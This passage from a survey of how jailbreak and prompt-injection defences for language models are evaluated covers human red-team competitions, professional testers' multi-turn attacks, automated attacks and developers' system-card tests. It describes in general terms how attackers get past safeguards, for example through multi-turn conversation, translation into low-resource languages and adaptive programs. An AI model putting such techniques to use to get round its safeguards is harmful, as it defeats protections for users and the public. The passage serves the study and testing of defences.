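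The correction works only if the hard items in the test are a fair sample of the hard items in the original collection. Prompts selected because they beat this guard are not a fair sample, and neither are new prompts written to beat it. Testers should therefore measure difficulty with systems other than this guard.

Testers should also fix the selection rule before they see the final results, including the number of prompts, the judge and when to stop improving an attack. Kazemi and colleagues had a clear stopping rule, a score below 70%, but they replaced one of the two Gemini models with a newer version partway through. Zhang and colleagues compared their selection rules on the same models they reported results on. Because of regression to the mean, the winning rule's ASR may be lower on new models, though probably only slightly, since they compared only four rules.

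## Human attackers and tests of systems in use

The attacks in the experiments described so far came from published lists or from programs. A person attacking a chatbot can try an idea, read the answer and switch to a very different one. Studies of human attackers therefore give some idea of which attacks the lists and programs miss.

### A competition with more than 500 participants

Alongside their automated attacks, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition that more than 500 people entered. Participants attempted prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, in the simulated workplace AgentDojo. The competition covered ten models and five defences. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell participants that some challenges might include a defence.

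In each of 29 scenarios, people and the search program attacked the same combination of task, model and defence. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 20 (69%) and a static attack succeeded in none.

Part of the gap comes from the number of people. Up to several hundred attempted each scenario, while the program had a single run of at most 800 queries. If each of 100 people has only a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.95^100). Individuals did not do much better than the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than it.

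Nasr and colleagues expect the program to do much better with several independent runs, because its results vary widely. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of success in each run, at least one of three runs would succeed in 97% of scenarios. The real gain would be smaller, since some scenarios are harder than others. The competition is therefore strong evidence that people can break all these defended systems, but weaker evidence that a skilled person is a better attacker than a program.

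The competition is also a poor way to measure how much each defence helps. For every defence, the organisers ran the same task with and without it and calculated the share of submissions that succeeded. This share was higher with the defence in place in 17 of the 30 pairs of results (counted from the published tables). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A guard that can only block text does not help an attacker, so the difference almost certainly comes from who took part and how often they submitted. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners, and people who submit the same text repeatedly, can lower the success rate. Participants may also have reused texts that had already worked on the undefended version of the task.

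MELON, which compares two runs of the model, was the exception. With it, the share of successful submissions fell on five of the six models, including from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Participants still found 69 successful injections against MELON. Three of the results with a defence are 0.0%, so unless a few successes were rounded down to zero, the attackers' perfect score on the 29 scenarios does not extend to the whole competition.

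The prizes influenced the attacks too. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text in each challenge and deducted points for length from every participant's score. Participants therefore had a reason to shorten attacks that already worked and little reason to try long, elaborate ones.

### Professional testers against four jailbreak defences

In an earlier study of jailbreaks, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had the attacks carried out by professional testers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers. Most of the testers had already attacked at least three leading models before those models were released. They worked through an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's internals.

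The test used 240 harmful requests and four defences, all applied to a small Llama 3 model:

- RR is the method that Nasr and colleagues tested under the name Circuit Breakers.
- LAT trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity.
- DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has started a harmful answer.
- CYGNET is a closed commercial system that uses circuit breaking to detect harmful content.

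A tester had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the attempt succeeded only in part, another tester started from scratch, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. Li and colleagues compared the results with six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer. In the column for all six, a request counts as broken if any of the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers, ASR | All six automated attacks, ASR | Best automated attack, ASR |
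|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) |

Li and colleagues could not run the automated attacks on CYGNET, so they quote results from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. They advise against comparing those two figures directly with the 70.4%.

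The other three defences ranked in the same order under the automated attacks and the human testers, with RR best and DERTA worst, so the automated attacks were of some use for ranking. But the gap between RR and LAT was only four requests out of 240 under the automated attacks, compared with 57 under the human testers.

The best automated attack also depended on the defence. GPTFuzzer came a close second to GCG against DERTA, with a success rate of 34.2%, but never succeeded against LAT.

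RR has been tested against several kinds of attack, so it is useful for comparing static and adaptive tests. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues selected on undefended models succeeded 7% of the time against a model apparently trained with RR. The six automated attacks together succeeded 8.3% of the time, human testers 51.7%, and the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues 100%. The studies used different requests and judges, but these differences can hardly explain such a wide range. Even the human testers' success rate was far below what an attacker could achieve.

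### Conversations or human skill

The human testers had an important advantage because they could hold a conversation with the model, while all six automated attacks used single prompts. About 92% of the human successes on these requests took more than one message. The testers succeeded with a single message on only about 6% of all requests (calculated from the published figures), but this is a poor guide to how well people would do if limited to one message, since the testers had no reason to limit themselves.

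The study therefore can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of human skill. In the grid by Wang and colleagues, X-Teaming, a program that plans and adapts conversations, got past guards that stopped most other attacks. This suggests that conversation may explain a good part of the gap. Li and colleagues propose a future study that limits people to one message, which would help separate the two effects.

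Other differences worked against the human testers. GCG and one other automated attack used the model's internals. The final check on human successes was also stricter, because GPT-4o had to confirm each one after reviewers accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of them, depending on the defence.

GPT-4o marked 630 answers to the automated attacks as harmful, but human reviewers rejected 166 of them. Some of the rejected answers covered only part of the request, and others were unrelated to it. Without this check, the automated attacks would have appeared to succeed about a third more often than they did.

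### Uneven effort and shared habits

Human testing is slow and expensive. At 30 minutes each, first attempts at 240 requests can take up to 120 hours per defence. Testing all 41 of Luo and Han's set-ups this way on a single model could take 4,920 hours for first attempts alone. Li and colleagues say human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

Testing every defence under the same conditions is also hard. The group of testers changed during the study, although at least six people worked on each defence. The testers also learned as they went along. One reported having to invent a new trick for LAT because one that had often worked on CYGNET was almost useless against it. Defences attacked late in a study therefore face more experienced testers than those attacked early.

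In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested a model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. The testers were not biosecurity specialists and struggled to get answers to biosecurity questions within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and let them choose their questions, stopping after a total of 240 hours of work. The testers obtained answers to 51.2% of the 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks together. The unlearning clearly failed, but the 51.2% figure can't be compared with those for the other defences, and a team with more knowledge of biology might have done better still.

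Testers may also share habits and so miss the same attacks. Everyone in the study was a native English speaker from the United States or Canada and received the same training. Such a team might never try translating a request into Bengali or Zulu, although attacks of this kind got past several guards in the full grids. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human attackers how the defences work, which their own competition did not do.

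Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, with sensitive material removed. Other researchers can study these attacks, but replaying them is a static test. A message that a tester wrote in reply to one model's answer may make no sense after another model's answer, so a new defence could do well on the collection without being any harder for people to break.

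### How developers choose attacks

Companies that release models publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities and safety tests. The companies usually test the model's safety training separately from the guards around it, so a score in a system card often reflects only some of the defences a user would face.

OpenAI's evaluations hub, a web page that collects the company's safety results, describes tests with two fixed sets of jailbreaks. One is StrongREJECT, which uses common attacks from published research, and the other consists of prompts that human testers wrote.

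OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a static and an adaptive test. For the static test, programs wrote prompts related to biology, violence and cybersecurity to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI then gave the same prompts to Astra and two of its predecessors. It ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the public version.

This choice of prompts puts the older models at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges that their lower scores are expected, and Phang and colleagues measured the same effect in tests of language understanding. Astra's lead on the static test therefore probably overstates how much more robust it is than the older models.

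Astra may have had another advantage, since OpenAI trains its models on program-generated attacks. To check whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a program that had not supplied any training data. This was sensible, but it does not remove the bias against the older models.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the prompts came from the same static set, this comparison has the same bias.

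The adaptive test uses programs that converse with each model and change their strategy in response to its answers. A model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes as n grows. If attempts were independent, a model that resists 91.5% of them would pass only 41% of the time with ten attempts, and one that resists 59% would pass 0.5% of the time. In practice they are not independent, because a model may refuse some requests every time, which raises the pass rate, and an attacker that learns from each refusal lowers it. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. This is better evidence of progress than the static result, because the attacking programs adapted to each model and were quite different from those used in training.

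For prompt injection, the card instead uses an average, the share of single queries in which the model resisted the attack. For instructions hidden in outside material, this share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The improvement is large, but at the new rate an attacker with 800 independent tries would still have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and carries out new rounds of automated attacks. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a good way to check that a repair still works, but it can't reveal a new weakness.

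According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company updates its conversation tests to follow new threats and changes in attackers' behaviour. After an update, a new model's scores can be compared with an older model's only if Anthropic also runs the older model on the updated tests.

Developers can learn from each other's results only if they use the same test. The MLCommons benchmark by Maple and colleagues provides one, but its attacks are not adapted to any particular system, so a good score does not show how well a system would resist an attacker who had studied that system.

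### Testing the whole system

Some tests include a model's safeguards. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that its own staff and outside testers attacked the model's cybersecurity safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Testers of a safeguard like this also have to count any harmful answers from the older model.

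Companies also invite outsiders to attack a product and pay them if they succeed. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt to get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions in a biological safety set. The prompt had to work in a new chat in the Codex desktop program without triggering moderation, so participants had to get past the moderation as well as the model. They could apply from April 2026 and test until late July.

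An offer like this lets people adapt their attacks to the system that customers use. If nobody wins, the result is hard to interpret because it depends on how many skilled people tried and for how long. Requiring one prompt to work on all five questions also excludes attackers who need a different prompt for each question, although they would be just as dangerous in real use.

### When published attacks stop working

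Choosing attacks by their results on undefended models is also difficult with the newest commercial models. Luo and Han left these models out of their main experiment partly because ASRs in the pilot runs were near zero.

Such low scores make it almost impossible to choose between attacks. An attack that succeeds on 1% of requests has a 37% chance of scoring zero in a test of 100 requests. The problem was already visible on Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six models Luo and Han used for selection. On that model, 13 of the 19 attacks did no better than plain requests with the same number of tries.

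A test with thousands of requests can distinguish between attacks that would all score zero on a shorter list, but it costs far more to run. If an attack fails on all of N requests, the upper 95% confidence limit for its ASR is roughly 3/N, or 3% for 100 requests. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack, so an attack that never succeeded would have an upper limit of about 0.04%.

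A model with a near-zero ASR for published attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, as the human testers' success against CYGNET shows. Developers of leading models have probably seen the published attacks and trained against many of them, so these attacks are the least likely to succeed.

OpenAI makes up for the lack of successful attacks by writing new prompts against its earlier models and letting adaptive programs make many attempts. Outside researchers can do the same where providers allow it, but they usually can't switch off a commercial model's built-in guards to find out which part of the system stopped an attack. Luo and Han suggest that researchers use companies' own testing programmes, where these offer control over the internal safeguards. Researchers could then choose attacks using the model without its guards and rerun them with each guard in place, as they already do with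 open models.
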